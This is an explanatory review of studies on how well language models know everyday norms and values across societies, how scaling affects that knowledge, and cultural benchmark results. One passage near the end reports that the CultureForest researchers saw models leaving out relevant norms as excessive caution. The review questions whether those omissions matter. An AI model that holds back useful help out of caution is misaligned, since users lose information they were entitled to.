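Models did much worse on a test of Iranian politeness. At the end of a ride, a taxi driver in Iran may tell a passenger, "Be my guest this time." The passenger should insist on paying, because the offer is an example of *taarof*, a system of ritual politeness in which people often don't mean what they say literally. For *We Politely Insist*, Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025) wrote 450 role-play scenarios and had five models reply as one of the characters. GPT-4 then judged whether each reply matched the expected behaviour, which the researchers had taken from academic and cultural sources and checked with native speakers.

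When the situation called for taarof, the models behaved appropriately only 34–42% of the time, compared with 81.8% for native Persian speakers. The models did much better (76–93%) when the situation called for directness. General politeness didn't help much. An automatic classifier rated about 84% of Llama 3's replies as at least somewhat polite, but only 41.7% of its replies in situations that called for taarof met Iranian expectations.

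This doesn't prove that models know less about Iranian norms than American ones, since the tasks were very different. The American study told the model what to estimate and asked for a number. In the taxi scenario, the model had to recognise that a norm applied and find the right words. All five models also date from 2024. DeepSeek V3's success rate rose from 36.6% to 68.6% when the researchers translated the scenarios into Persian, so it evidently knew more about taarof than its English replies showed.

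### Can a system learn norms without living among people?

Strong theories of embodied cognition hold that people understand concepts through physical experience, so a system with no such experience shouldn't understand how to behave on a bus, for example. Strimling and colleagues argue that their results count against this view, because the models lacked this experience yet predicted Americans' judgements better than almost any individual American's own ratings did. More moderate theories can accommodate the finding, because they hold that people can also acquire social knowledge from language that describes others' experiences.

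An earlier study also gave evidence that text contains this knowledge. *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* (Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues, 2024) compared chatbots with people on a test of how to act in social situations. Mittelstädt told PsyPost that social conventions "are encoded as readable patterns" in the models' training text, and that some models judged these situations better than people on average. One of the chatbots, Google's Gemini, sometimes rated the same action as the best option in one run and the worst in another.

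The argument is strongest against the claim that each learner needs first-hand experience to predict what others will find appropriate. It is weaker evidence that experience is unnecessary altogether, because the people who wrote the training text had been to funerals and job interviews, and a model that learns from their accounts still depends on that experience. The results also do not show how children learn norms, since a child reads far less than a model and can watch how people react.

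Strimling and colleagues suggest that the shared errors may show the limits of learning from text, and that complete social understanding may also require experience. The Iranian study offers some support for this. Heritage speakers, who typically learn Persian from their families while living abroad, behaved appropriately in 60.0% of the scenarios that called for taarof, well below native speakers but above the 42.3% for people with no Iranian background. But DeepSeek V3 scored higher than the heritage speakers when given the scenarios in Persian, so its difficulty in English can't have been due entirely to a lack of experience.

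Haggstrom points out that the study tested the models' knowledge of norms, not their inclination to follow them. The models also did not learn purely from text, because post-training rewarded them for answers that people preferred. Testing base models on the same 555 scenarios would help show how much of the ability comes from pre-training.

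## Do models know how norms differ between societies and change over time?

People all over the world think it's inappropriate to listen to music on headphones at a funeral but fine while walking down the street, as Kimmo Eriksson points out in Mälardalen University's *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms* (2025). A model can therefore guess a lot about other countries' norms from American norms alone.

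Eriksson, Irina Vartanova and Pontus Strimling tested how much more than this four models know, using the 90-society survey and its 150 scenarios. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* reports that GPT-5, which they tested first, made societies look too similar and did better on behaviours that people consider vulgar. They publicly registered both patterns as predictions before testing GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both predictions held for all three models.

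| Model | Correlation within a society | Correlation across societies | Compression ratio | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.85 |

All four models ordered the scenarios well within one society, but were poor at identifying which societies are more accepting of a given behaviour. Depending on the model, 49% to 66% of scenarios had a correlation below 0.3, the level at which the estimates account for only about 9% of the variation between societies.

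Claude Opus 4.6 had the smallest average error but also the lowest correlation across societies. All four models rated behaviour as less acceptable than people did, and the gap was smallest for Claude (0.19 points, against 0.64 for GPT-5.4). A model can reduce its error in every country by getting the general level right, without knowing how the countries differ.

The compression ratios show that the models estimated differences between societies at less than half their measured size. Sampling noise in the survey explains little of this, since correcting for it raises the ratios only to between 0.47 and 0.54. A general reluctance to use the ends of the scale doesn't explain it either, because the models exaggerated differences between behaviours within a society. Their ratings varied 1.3 to 1.6 times as much from one scenario to another as people's did.

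In the American study, models came closer to the average than nearly every participant. Here, the results varied widely between societies. GPT-5.4 came closer to the average than 92% of respondents in one society but only 2% in another, and Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 17% to 99%. This is probably partly because the models were too strict. A model that orders the scenarios correctly but rates them all half a point too low can still be further from the average than an ordinary respondent.

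### Kissing and flirting, but not talking

The models did far better on some behaviours than others. GPT-5's correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing, 0.58 for flirting and 0.42 for cursing, but only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The other models did well and poorly on much the same behaviours.

Across the 15 behaviours, the models' accuracy had a correlation of 0.88 with how often people in the survey named vulgarity, rather than inconsiderateness or a lack of sense, as the main objection. When the researchers controlled for the amount of disagreement between societies across the 150 scenarios, the correlation with vulgarity was still between 0.48 and 0.54. This suggests that kissing isn't easier for models only because societies disagree about it more, which gives a model more to detect. Inconsiderateness made little difference, and the models did slightly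 worse on behaviours that people found senseless.

The researchers suggest that people write more explicitly about cultural differences in vulgar behaviour than in other behaviour. A travel guide might warn couples not to kiss in public, but it probably wouldn't mention how locals feel about reading a newspaper on a bus. Vulgar behaviour was also a sensitive topic for the survey. To satisfy local ethics reviews, Eriksson and colleagues left out the questions about kissing in Saudi Arabia and the questions about kissing and flirting in Kuwait.

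Nobody has checked this explanation against the models' training text, and there are other possible explanations. Whether people find something vulgar hardly depends on the situation, so a model that knows a society's attitude to kissing can apply it on a bus, in a park and at a party. Attitudes to talking may require separate knowledge of each place. The researchers also note that vulgarity is related to moral concerns about purity, so the models may understand those concerns in general rather than attitudes to kissing in particular. Fifteen behaviours are too few to decide between these explanations, although the pattern remained when the researchers removed any one behaviour from GPT-5's results.

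### Do models know richer countries better?

Models appear to know how norms differ between societies and change over time, but their accuracy varies by society. The researchers subtracted each model's general strictness towards a society and measured the remaining error. For GPT-5, this ranged from 0.60 points in the best-estimated society to 1.34 in the worst. In all four models, the error was smaller in societies that scored higher on the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure that combines income, education and life expectancy (correlations from −0.52 to −0.77).

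But two features of the human ratings explain most of this. In more developed societies, average ratings tend to vary more between scenarios, which favors models that exaggerate this variation. Norms in these societies also tend to be closer to the world average, which makes them easier to guess. After the researchers adjusted for both, a weak link with development remained for GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not clearly for the other two models. The adjustment is imperfect because development is closely correlated with the variation between scenarios (0.71), so it is hard to say how much each contributes.

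A comparison between regions also suggests that the models' greater accuracy for rich countries doesn't come mainly from specific knowledge of those countries. The models ranked the scenarios more accurately for Western societies (average correlations of 0.86 to 0.91) than for African ones (0.76 to 0.79). But when people in a Western society rated a scenario one point above the world average, the models' estimates rose by only 0.18 to 0.29 points, compared with 0.26 to 0.44 for Asian societies. The models seem to reflect the distinctive norms of Western societies no better than those of Asian ones, and perhaps less well.

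### Asking in the local language

The main test used English prompts, although people had answered the survey in their own languages. If Turkish text contains more about Turkish norms than English text does, a prompt in Turkish might bring out knowledge that an English prompt doesn't. The researchers tested this with 30 scenarios in 16 societies, using the survey's own translations.

The new prompts helped a little. The correlation across societies rose by 0.04 to 0.12, and the average error fell by 0.02 to 0.11 points. The models' estimates also differed more between societies, closing 22% to 69% of the gap to a compression ratio of 1. Every model still underestimated the differences between societies.

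Larger differences aren't necessarily more accurate, though. The researchers asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each of the four countries' languages. When Claude Opus 4.6 was asked about each country in that country's own language, its compression ratio rose from 0.41 to 0.80, but its estimates followed the real differences no more closely than before. Asking about all four countries in the same foreign language also increased the spread of Claude's estimates, so some of the increase came from the change of language rather than from knowledge of the country. When GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were asked in each country's own language, their estimates matched the real differences slightly better, but chance could easily explain the improvement.

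Algeria and Saudi Arabia offer a cleaner test, because people in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. If a model fully captured how their norms differ, its estimated difference would grow by one point for every point of real difference. The four models' estimates changed by between −0.02 and 0.10 points in English and between −0.19 and 0.06 in Arabic, so none could tell the two countries' norms apart. The models may have relied on a general picture of Arab countries, but the researchers tested only this pair.

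### When the prompt names no society

When the researchers asked for ratings without mentioning a country, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own ratings for the United States. Claude Opus 4.6's were closest to its ratings for Australia, with the United States second. Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom were also among the closest matches.

This didn't happen because the models' estimates put the United States near the middle of the range, as a typical country. When the researchers ranked the 90 societies from most to least typical in each model's estimates, the United States came between 40th and 81st.

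The models' default answers match each model's portrayal of Americans better than they match the Americans in the survey. When the researchers compared these answers with what people in each society had said, the United States was only the 4th to 24th closest match, so it's not clear that models apply American norms by default. The test asked only for ratings, so it also doesn't show which country's norms a model would follow when writing an email or giving advice.

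### Twenty years of change

Michele Gelfand and colleagues had surveyed 26 of the same societies between 2000 and 2003, using 120 of the same scenarios. Eriksson and colleagues compared the two surveys and found that norms had changed little, but that the changes were similar almost everywhere. In the 22 societies of their main comparison, crying became more acceptable by 0.56 points on average and listening to headphones by 0.48. Flirting and arguing became less acceptable, by 0.34 and 0.31 points.

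To test whether models know about these changes, the researchers asked each model to estimate people's ratings today and twenty years ago, and took the difference as its estimate of the change. They also repeated the analysis without the headphones scenarios, because the spread of personal audio devices is an unusually well-documented reason for a norm to change.

| | Direction right | Direction right, without headphones | Correlation with real change | Correlation, without headphones |
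|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52% | 50% | 0.24 | −0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 45% | 0.00 | −0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 46% | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 62% | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Always guessing that the norm loosened | 56% | 51% | – | – |

Three of the models did worse than they would have by always guessing that the norm had loosened. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to have some ability to predict the size of the changes, but this disappeared when the headphones scenarios were excluded. The remaining scenarios included crying, where norms had loosened even more than for headphones, and in all 22 societies. The models' training data probably contained much more about people wearing headphones everywhere than about people becoming more tolerant of crying.

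Gemini 3.1 Pro did better, and its estimates still had a correlation of 0.35 with the real changes when the headphones scenario was excluded. But it greatly underestimated the size of the changes. In those same scenarios, its estimate changed by only 0.08 points for each point of real change. Its advantage over always guessing that norms loosened is also uncertain, because the margin of error on its 65% score runs from 56% to 74%.

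The test is hard because most of the changes were small and some may not be real, since the two surveys questioned different people with somewhat different questionnaires. A model could also lose points for correctly describing a change among the general public that did not happen among the students who dominate the newer survey.

### Broad values are easier to place than to follow

Models do better at describing how countries differ in their values. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, used the World Values Survey to place 40 countries on a map with two scales. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from a concern with survival to a concern with self-expression. They then asked Qwen3.6-Plus, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash to predict how people in each country would answer the same survey questions.

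When the prompt named only the country, the models placed it on average 0.15 to 0.24 units from its most recent surveyed position. For comparison, the average country lies 0.40 units from the centre of the map. The models also compressed the differences between countries only a little. They made countries significantly too similar in only three of the eight combinations of model and scale, and the lowest ratio was 0.65.

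The two studies used different models and measures, so the contrast with everyday norms is only approximate, but it makes sense for two reasons. A country's place on the map combines answers to ten questions, so errors on individual questions can cancel out. Researchers have also published and discussed such maps for decades, while few people have written about how Algerians and Saudis differ over eating on a bus.

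These models reproduced changes in values less well. In the ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction, the typical model captured only about half of the movement (between 45% and 68%). Six countries had turned back towards earlier values, and the four models reproduced a sharp turn of at least half the real size in only 4 of 24 cases. They also showed movement in countries where little had changed.

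In *ChronoCulture*, Saha, Khurana and colleagues (2026) examined changes in answers to individual survey questions, which a country's overall position can hide. In Bangladesh, for example, the share of people who thought army rule a very bad way to govern fell from 70.1% in 1996 to 38.9% in 2018. The researchers collected 10,360 such pairs of results from 72 countries and asked six models, including GPT-5.4, to predict the full range of answers in both years. For each model, they excluded the quarter of cases in which its prediction without a date in the prompt matched none of the surveys well, so ignorance of the country alone does not explain the remaining failures.

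Where opinion had shifted noticeably between the two survey years, both of a model's predictions were closer to the same year's survey in 80–87% of cases. Each prediction was closer to the survey from its own year in only 9–15%. The models judged the direction of change better than its size, at least for large shifts, but this varied by subject. They got the direction right for 82–94% of large shifts in attitudes to family and life priorities, but for only about half of those on democracy and inequality.

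The studies also tested which period a model describes when the prompt gives no date. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found that models' answers matched the most recent survey best in five countries, and suggested that the people who rate answers during post-training pass on present-day opinions. Daryani and colleagues also found that the latest survey was the best match when they averaged over all countries. But when they took each country separately, it was the best match for only 36% to 57% of them, and the models' answers were on average 4.5 to 7 years behind it.

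Adding a date to the prompt did little to correct this. Saha and colleagues found that, on average, it helped only when they asked about the earlier year and opinion had changed a lot since then.

### Do models lack the knowledge, or do the prompts miss it?

The evidence that models do poorly on everyday norms comes from samples made up largely of students. To test whether this explained the poor performance, the researchers asked GPT-5 specifically about university students in 54 societies. Its answers correlated with the students' ratings at 0.30, compared with 0.28 when the prompt mentioned people in general. The students' average ratings were also almost identical to those of the full samples. The respondents' age and occupation therefore can't explain much of the models' poor performance. The samples could still be unusual in other ways, and nationally representative ratings would be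 a stronger test.

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* leaves open whether the models lack the knowledge or the prompts fail to elicit it. A model may have learned which societies are stricter but give overly cautious estimates of how much they differ. That could explain the compression but not the low correlations, because halving every difference leaves the order of the societies unchanged. So either the models haven't learned the right order, or they have learned it but don't use it in their answers.

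Some evidence suggests that models have learned more about norms than their answers show. Prompts in local languages helped a little. In a smaller test with 30 scenarios, GPT-5.4's correlation across societies rose from 0.21 to 0.31 when it was asked directly how appropriate a behaviour was, instead of being asked to predict people's ratings. The same change made no difference to Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did some reasoning before answering, had higher correlations than the two models that didn't, but four models are too few to show that reasoning was the cause.

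*Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often have cultural knowledge that doesn't surface unless the prompt makes the cultural context explicit. The prompts here already named the society, so missing context can't be the main problem, though naming a society may not be enough to draw out that knowledge. Similarly, Daryani and colleagues point out that when adding a year to the prompt doesn't help, the model may still contain information about that year that such a simple instruction can't retrieve.

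People who ask a chatbot about manners abroad will probably name the country and ask a simple question, much as the researchers did. The reason the answer is unreliable makes little difference to them. It matters more to developers, who could fix a prompting problem without new data but would need better sources if the models had never learned the differences.

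## Does more training compute improve a model's picture of a population?

Developers who want a model to know more about a society can collect material about it, or they can train a larger model on more text of every kind and hope this knowledge improves too. Ziems and colleagues tested the second approach by measuring how closely models predict the distribution of people's answers to the World Values Survey. More training compute improved predictions for every country they examined. But when they compared models from different developers, a model's general ability was closely related to its accuracy for Canada and almost unrelated to its accuracy for Pakistan.

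### What a scaling law describes

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) counts it in floating-point operations, such as a single addition or multiplication. As a rule of thumb, the total is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) processed in training. Training a model with a billion parameters on 17 billion tokens takes about 10²⁰ operations.

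Loss measures how wrong a model's predictions are. In pre-training, it is low when the model gives a high probability to the word that actually comes next. A scaling law describes how loss falls as compute grows:

log(loss) ≈ β × log(compute) + α

Here α sets the starting level and β, which is negative, sets the rate of improvement. If β is −0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, so the loss falls by 11%. The next tenfold increase removes 11% of the remaining loss. This relationship is a power law, and it forms a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes.

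The tutorial *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that these laws became influential because they hold over many orders of magnitude, so developers can use models trained with little compute to predict how one trained with far more will perform. Under the first well-known version, from 2020, model size should grow much faster than the amount of training text, but a later study with more careful training found that the two should grow at the same rate.

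A scaling law for text in general does not guarantee better predictions about any one population, because the average loss can fall while predictions about a small group hardly improve. *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale* (2023) raised this objection early and added that communities may disagree about what counts as good performance. If they do, no single curve can describe progress for all of them.

### Changing only the compute

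Comparing commercial models is a poor way to isolate the effect of training compute. A newer model has usually been trained with more compute, but its developer has probably also changed the training text, the architecture and the post-training. Any of these changes could explain better answers about Myanmar.

Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, avoided the problem by training their own models. They kept the architecture the same and set a series of compute budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations. Within each budget, they varied the balance between model size and the amount of training text, since a larger model uses up the budget on less text. This let them find the best balance for each budget and compare budgets fairly. They trained 85 models on each of three collections of text and released all 255.

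Ziems and colleagues gave the partly completed questionnaires to the 85 models trained on DCLM, a filtered collection of web pages. They measured each model's loss as the KL divergence between its predictions and people's answers. Loss fell as training compute rose, and compute explained 85% of the variance. Predictions also improved steadily for Myanmar, which the training text seldom mentions. Its slope of loss against compute was −0.25, and compute explained about 90% of the variance.

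This is strong evidence that compute caused the improvement, since the architecture and text source stayed the same, but weaker evidence that the models learned much about Myanmar. People nearly everywhere say that family is very important, so a model that learns this will improve its predictions for many countries. A larger model may also be better at using the respondent's earlier answers, such as how important religion is to her.

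### Thirty-five models from different developers

The controlled models are tiny by current standards. To study larger ones, Ziems and colleagues tested 35 open base models with up to 70 billion parameters, from families such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma. They compared the models by general ability rather than training compute, because developers differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability. They combined scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning, programming and other skills into a single number, weighted to capture as much of the variation between models as possible, and this number captured 62% of it.

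This number explained 60% of the variance in the models' loss for Canada, but only 8% for Myanmar and 6% for Pakistan. Among the individual tests, two tests of everyday common sense best predicted a low loss for Canada, with correlations of −0.78 and −0.73. In one of them, a model chooses the most plausible continuation of an ordinary scene. Programming scores had a much weaker correlation (−0.38). A model that becomes more capable mainly by writing better code may therefore gain little at predicting what Canadians think.

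Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, found a closer link between general ability and predicting people. They asked 45 models, some post-trained, to predict how groups of people had answered questions from 20 datasets. Within model families, scores generally rose in proportion to the logarithm of model size. Scores also had a 0.939 correlation with those on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning. But this result averages over people from more than 130 countries, so the correlation could easily be weak for Pakistan.

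### Why steady progress can disappear in a comparison

Predictions for Myanmar improve steadily with compute, yet general ability hardly predicts a model's performance there. Part of the explanation is that the first result is about the slope and the second is about the variance explained. The slope measures how fast predictions improve, and the variance explained measures how closely the models follow the line. Models can improve quickly on average and still have a weak fit if they are scattered widely around the line.

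The rest of the answer probably lies in the models' training text. For example, three developers might each release two models, with developer A's training text covering a certain country well, B's less well and C's hardly at all.

| Model | General ability | Divergence for the country |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| A2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| B1 | 2 | 0.90 |
| B2 | 3 | 0.65 |
| C1 | 3 | 0.85 |
| C2 | 4 | 0.60 |

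Each developer's second model improves on its first by 0.25. But across all six models, general ability explains only about 5% of the variance, and the fitted line falls by 0.03 per step. The more capable models come from developers with less text about the country, which hides most of the benefit.

The 35 real models differ in similar ways. They include BLOOM and XGLM, whose training data covers many languages, and Microsoft's Phi models, whose training data includes synthetic textbook-style text. Such text can help a model do well on general tests without teaching it much about Myanmar. The models in the controlled series all trained on the same collection of text, so differences in training data did not add scatter to their results.

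Ziems and colleagues did not test this explanation by varying the amount of text about Myanmar, and noise in the survey data may also have weakened the fit. They expect predictions for under-represented populations to improve more slowly, though the weak fit alone doesn't establish that. It does show that someone who needs better predictions about Myanmar can't rely on choosing the model with the best general scores.

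### How often a country appears in the training text

Ziems and colleagues tested whether training text could account for the uneven fits by counting mentions of each country's largest cities in a billion-token sample of DCLM. They found 27,107 mentions of ten Canadian cities, 3,627 of ten Pakistani ones and 761 of ten in Myanmar. General ability predicted the models' performance better for countries whose cities appeared more often (rank correlation 0.8).

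The correlation is striking, but the published counts cover only eight countries, and the measure is crude. Pakistan had the weakest fit, although its cities appeared nearly five times as often as Myanmar's. The city lists leave out ambiguous names such as Hyderabad, but the Libyan list still includes Tripoli, which is also a city in Lebanon. The counts also come from DCLM, while the 35 models learned from other mixtures of text, many of them unpublished.

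Other studies support the general idea. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counted mentions of 215 countries and territories in the training text of the model OLMo-2. A few, such as the United States and France, appeared very often, while the vast majority appeared far less often.

Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, showed how such an imbalance affects what a model writes. They had an earlier model, OLMo-7B, complete sentences about what a neighbour from each of 110 cultures was probably eating or wearing. They searched its training text for documents that linked each food or garment to the culture. The model produced more items memorised from such documents for cultures that appeared often in the text, and none for some rare ones. Otherwise, it named generic items such as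 t-shirts, or items from another culture, such as kimonos for Koreans.

Li and colleagues studied one model, so they couldn't show whether a larger one would make fewer of these substitutions. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, examined size and frequency together. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references were real and accurate. For 16 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, this formula explained 60% of the variance in quality:

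quality = σ(*a* × log *P* + *b* × log *S* + *c*)

*P* is the number of parameters and *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic, a stand-in for how often it appears in the training text. The constants *a*, *b* and *c* are estimated from the data, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1.

The researchers suggest that a model can recall a fact once the fact's signal is stronger than the interference from other facts. Facts interfere because a model has to store more of them than it has separate dimensions, so they overlap. In this account, repetition in the training text strengthens a fact's signal, and larger models have less interference, so they can recall rarer facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites earlier evidence of this from the BLOOM family, where accuracy on rare facts rose steadily with the logarithm of model size.

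The S-shaped curve also means that the same increase in model size can help some topics much more than others. Suppose the increase adds 1 to the sum inside the brackets. Quality rises from 0.05 to 0.12 for a topic that starts at −3, from 0.50 to 0.73 for one that starts at 0, and from 0.95 to 0.98 for one that starts at 3. If knowledge of societies followed this curve, a bigger model would improve most on moderately familiar societies. It would improve little on the most familiar ones and, at first, little on the most obscure.

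A model's knowledge of values may depend less on how often they appear in its training data than its knowledge of references does. It can't work out the title of an obscure paper from other papers, but it can make a reasonable guess about attitudes to family in Myanmar from attitudes elsewhere. This guess could be wrong where Myanmar is unusual.

### Do the gaps close or widen?

Every population can benefit from scale while some fall further behind. Held and colleagues measured this by dividing the loss for one group by the loss for a reference group:

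*G* = γ × *F*^Δβ

*F* is compute, γ sets the initial gap and Δβ is the difference between the two groups' rates of improvement. As compute grows, the gap narrows if Δβ is negative and widens if it is positive.

They applied the formula to written English from different countries, with American English as the reference. For each tenfold increase in compute, the gap narrowed by 0.3–0.5% for Canada and hardly changed for Singapore. It widened by 0.3–0.8% for Nigeria and 0.5–0.9% for Sri Lanka. Across ten varieties of English, the rate of relative improvement correlated at 0.82 to 0.84 with the number of English speakers online in each country when the samples were collected.

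These changes are small. Even at 0.8% per tenfold increase in compute, a thousandfold increase would widen Nigeria's gap by only about 2.4%, and the models would still predict Nigerian English better than before. *Pre-Trained Language Models Represent Some Geographic Populations Better Than Others* (2024) similarly found clear differences between populations, but these differences changed little across model sizes within a family.

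More training compute can also narrow gaps between subjects. For the smallest models trained on the collection of openly licensed text, loss was 29% higher on humanities questions than on science and mathematics questions, but at the largest compute budget the difference was within 5%. Academic subjects may converge because all of them are reasonably well documented somewhere in the text.

Held and colleagues also separated the effects of the two ways to use more training compute, a larger model and more text. Enlarging the model changed the performance gaps between varieties of English. Training a model of fixed size on more text of the same mixture improved performance on every variety but left the gaps almost unchanged.

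### Would 83 times the compute be enough for Myanmar?

Ziems and colleagues estimate that the divergence for Myanmar would approach zero with as little as 83 times the compute. They divide 0.48, the lowest value among the 35 models, by 0.25, the slope from the controlled series. This gives 1.92 orders of magnitude of compute, and 10^1.92 is about 83.

This calculation is right if the divergence itself falls by 0.25 with each tenfold increase in compute. But under a scaling law with logarithms on both sides, a slope of −0.25 means that each tenfold increase multiplies the divergence by 10^(−0.25), or 0.56. An 83-fold increase would then multiply it by 0.33, reducing it from 0.48 to about 0.16. That would be a large improvement, but it would still leave a noticeable error.

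In the caption to their graphs, the researchers describe the improvements as "log-linear", but that term has two meanings. Hu and colleagues use it for a score that rises in a straight line with the logarithm of size, and Held and colleagues use it for a power law. If −0.25 is the β in the scaling law, the correct forecast is 0.16. The straight line can't hold indefinitely, because it eventually predicts a negative divergence, which is impossible.

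Zero is also an unrealistic target because the survey is noisy. The researchers included groups with as few as 30 respondents. On a question with four options, even a model that exactly matched the whole population's opinions would have an expected divergence of about 3/(2 × 30), or 0.05, from the answers of 30 people. Under the power law, reducing the divergence from 0.48 to 0.05 would take about 8,500 times the compute.

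Another problem is that the starting point and the slope come from different sets of models. One of the 35 models, Yi 1.5 34B, was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens, which took roughly 7 × 10²³ operations, about 7,000 times the largest budget in the controlled series. Its divergence for Myanmar was at least 0.48. If the power law had held up to Yi's scale, the best controlled models would have had a divergence of at least 4.4, which is hard to believe because a model that gave four options equal probability could never score worse than 1.39. The straight-line version implies a value of at least 1.45, which is easier to believe but still poor.

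So the slope probably becomes shallower at larger scales, or doesn't carry over to models trained on other text. Ziems and colleagues cite earlier work in which a scaling law made accurate predictions 300 times beyond the range used to fit it. But they ask readers to treat their own extrapolations as rough magnitudes, and the one for Myanmar is doubtful even as a rough magnitude.

### Behaviour that compute did not improve

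The researchers also tested whether models could predict people's choices in about two dozen psychology experiments, many of them games in which players learn which option pays best. Most predictions improved with compute, but in six experiments the trend was indistinguishable from zero. In one of these, players could use what they learned about one option to judge another, because the options' payoffs were related. The researchers then trained models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters directly on human choices. In four of the five experiments where predictions had improved least with compute, the larger models still did no better than the smaller ones, although they did do better in two other experiments after the same training. Forecasts of how individual Americans' lives and habits changed over decades improved with compute, but so slowly that raising the best accuracy from 65% to 70% would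 take an estimated 1,000 times more compute. Compute seems to help less where people use mental shortcuts that models don't share, or where individuals differ in ways that the prompt doesn't reveal.

### From survey answers to everyday norms

All the World Values Survey results come from base models choosing between fixed options. Someone who wants advice about a funeral in Yangon won't supply a list of options, and will probably ask a post-trained chatbot, which may answer quite differently from a base model.

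The survey also asks mostly about values, and knowledge of norms may not improve in the same way. In the 90-society study, GPT-5 and three newer models reflected the distinctive norms of Western societies no better than those of Asian societies. If how often a country's name appears were the main influence, the models should have reflected Western norms better.

Researchers could test this directly because the controlled models are public. They could have all 85 models estimate the same 150 combinations of behaviour and situation for the same 90 societies, then check whether the cross-cultural correlation rises with compute.

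## Do newer and stronger models do better on cultural tests?

Comparisons of released chatbots can show whether the newest model is likely to give a better answer to a question about Polish history or Afghan business meetings, though they can't isolate the effect of training compute. The newest model usually does better on facts about a country. Progress is less regular on tasks that combine several norms, and some tests of how cultures resemble one another show no benefit from model size.

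### Facts about a country

*PUMA* (Dadas, Perełkiewicz et al., August 2026) used pictures to test models on Poland's history, contemporary life and geography, with 100 questions on each subject. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 70–72% correctly, depending on the subject, and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82–85%. Google's cheaper Flash models improved even more, from 40–53% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 79–86% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Some of the gain may come from better vision, since a model has to recognise a Polish monument before it can answer a question about it.

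Even the best models still do better in some regions' languages than in others. *Global PIQA* (2025) tests everyday common sense in more than 100 languages, and a model that guesses would get half the answers right. In October 2025, the best model for Sub-Saharan African languages scored 80.2% on them, compared with 95.6% for Western European languages. If models guess whenever they don't know, these scores correspond to knowing about 60% and 91% of the answers.

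Film ratings come closer to norms, because each country's rating system has its own standards for what is suitable for children. *CineSubBench* (Nayeem, Chakraborty and Rafiei, September 2026) gave models the subtitles of 1,012 films and asked for each film's rating in ten countries. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave exactly the right rating 78% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 65% and the much smaller GPT-5 Nano 44%. General ability helps, but it doesn't explain the 13-point gap between the two frontier models. A model may also recognise a well-known film from its dialogue and remember the rating without judging the content.

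### Choosing an answer and writing one

*CultureForest*, published in June 2026, shows how much a score depends on the form of the question. Each of its 5,378 questions describes a situation in one of 53 countries or regions and draws on three norms from the Cultural Atlas, an online guide to customs. One norm for business meetings in Afghanistan, for example, is that bargaining is an acceptable way to negotiate.

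In the easy version, the model picks the one option out of four that respects all three norms. In the medium version, it judges each option separately and gets credit only if all four judgements are right. In the hard version, it writes its own answer without seeing any options. Scores on this version run from −100 to 100, so they aren't percentages.

| Model | Easy (%) | Medium (%) | Hard (score) | Hard: gap between best and worst country |
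|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 94 | 40 | 52 | 81 |
| OpenAI o3 | 92 | 51 | 60 | 72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with reasoning | 94 | 49 | 45 | 79 |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 92 | 53 | 51 | 83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96 | 51 | 57 | 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 | 52 | 56 | 76 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 59 | 7 | 18 | 101 |

The leading models all score above 90% on the easy version, so it barely distinguishes them. None scores much above 50% on the medium version, but the drop exaggerates how much worse they do, because a model must judge all four options correctly to get a question right. A model that judged 85% of individual options correctly, with unrelated errors, would get all four right only 52% of the time.

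A model's hard score would be 100 if its answers followed every norm, −50 if they ignored every norm and −100 if they broke every norm. GPT-5.2's score of 51 means its answers followed about two thirds of the norms and didn't address most of the rest. It broke a norm in fewer than 1% of cases. The researchers see the omissions as excessive caution, but some may be harmless, since a useful reply about a business meeting in Kabul doesn't have to mention every custom that applies.

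*CCBENCH* (July 2026) found a similar pattern in health questions where models had to infer a person's cultural norms from hints. Models did much better when the person avoided a norm than when the person followed it. A model that ignored culture would look competent whenever the person avoided the norm.

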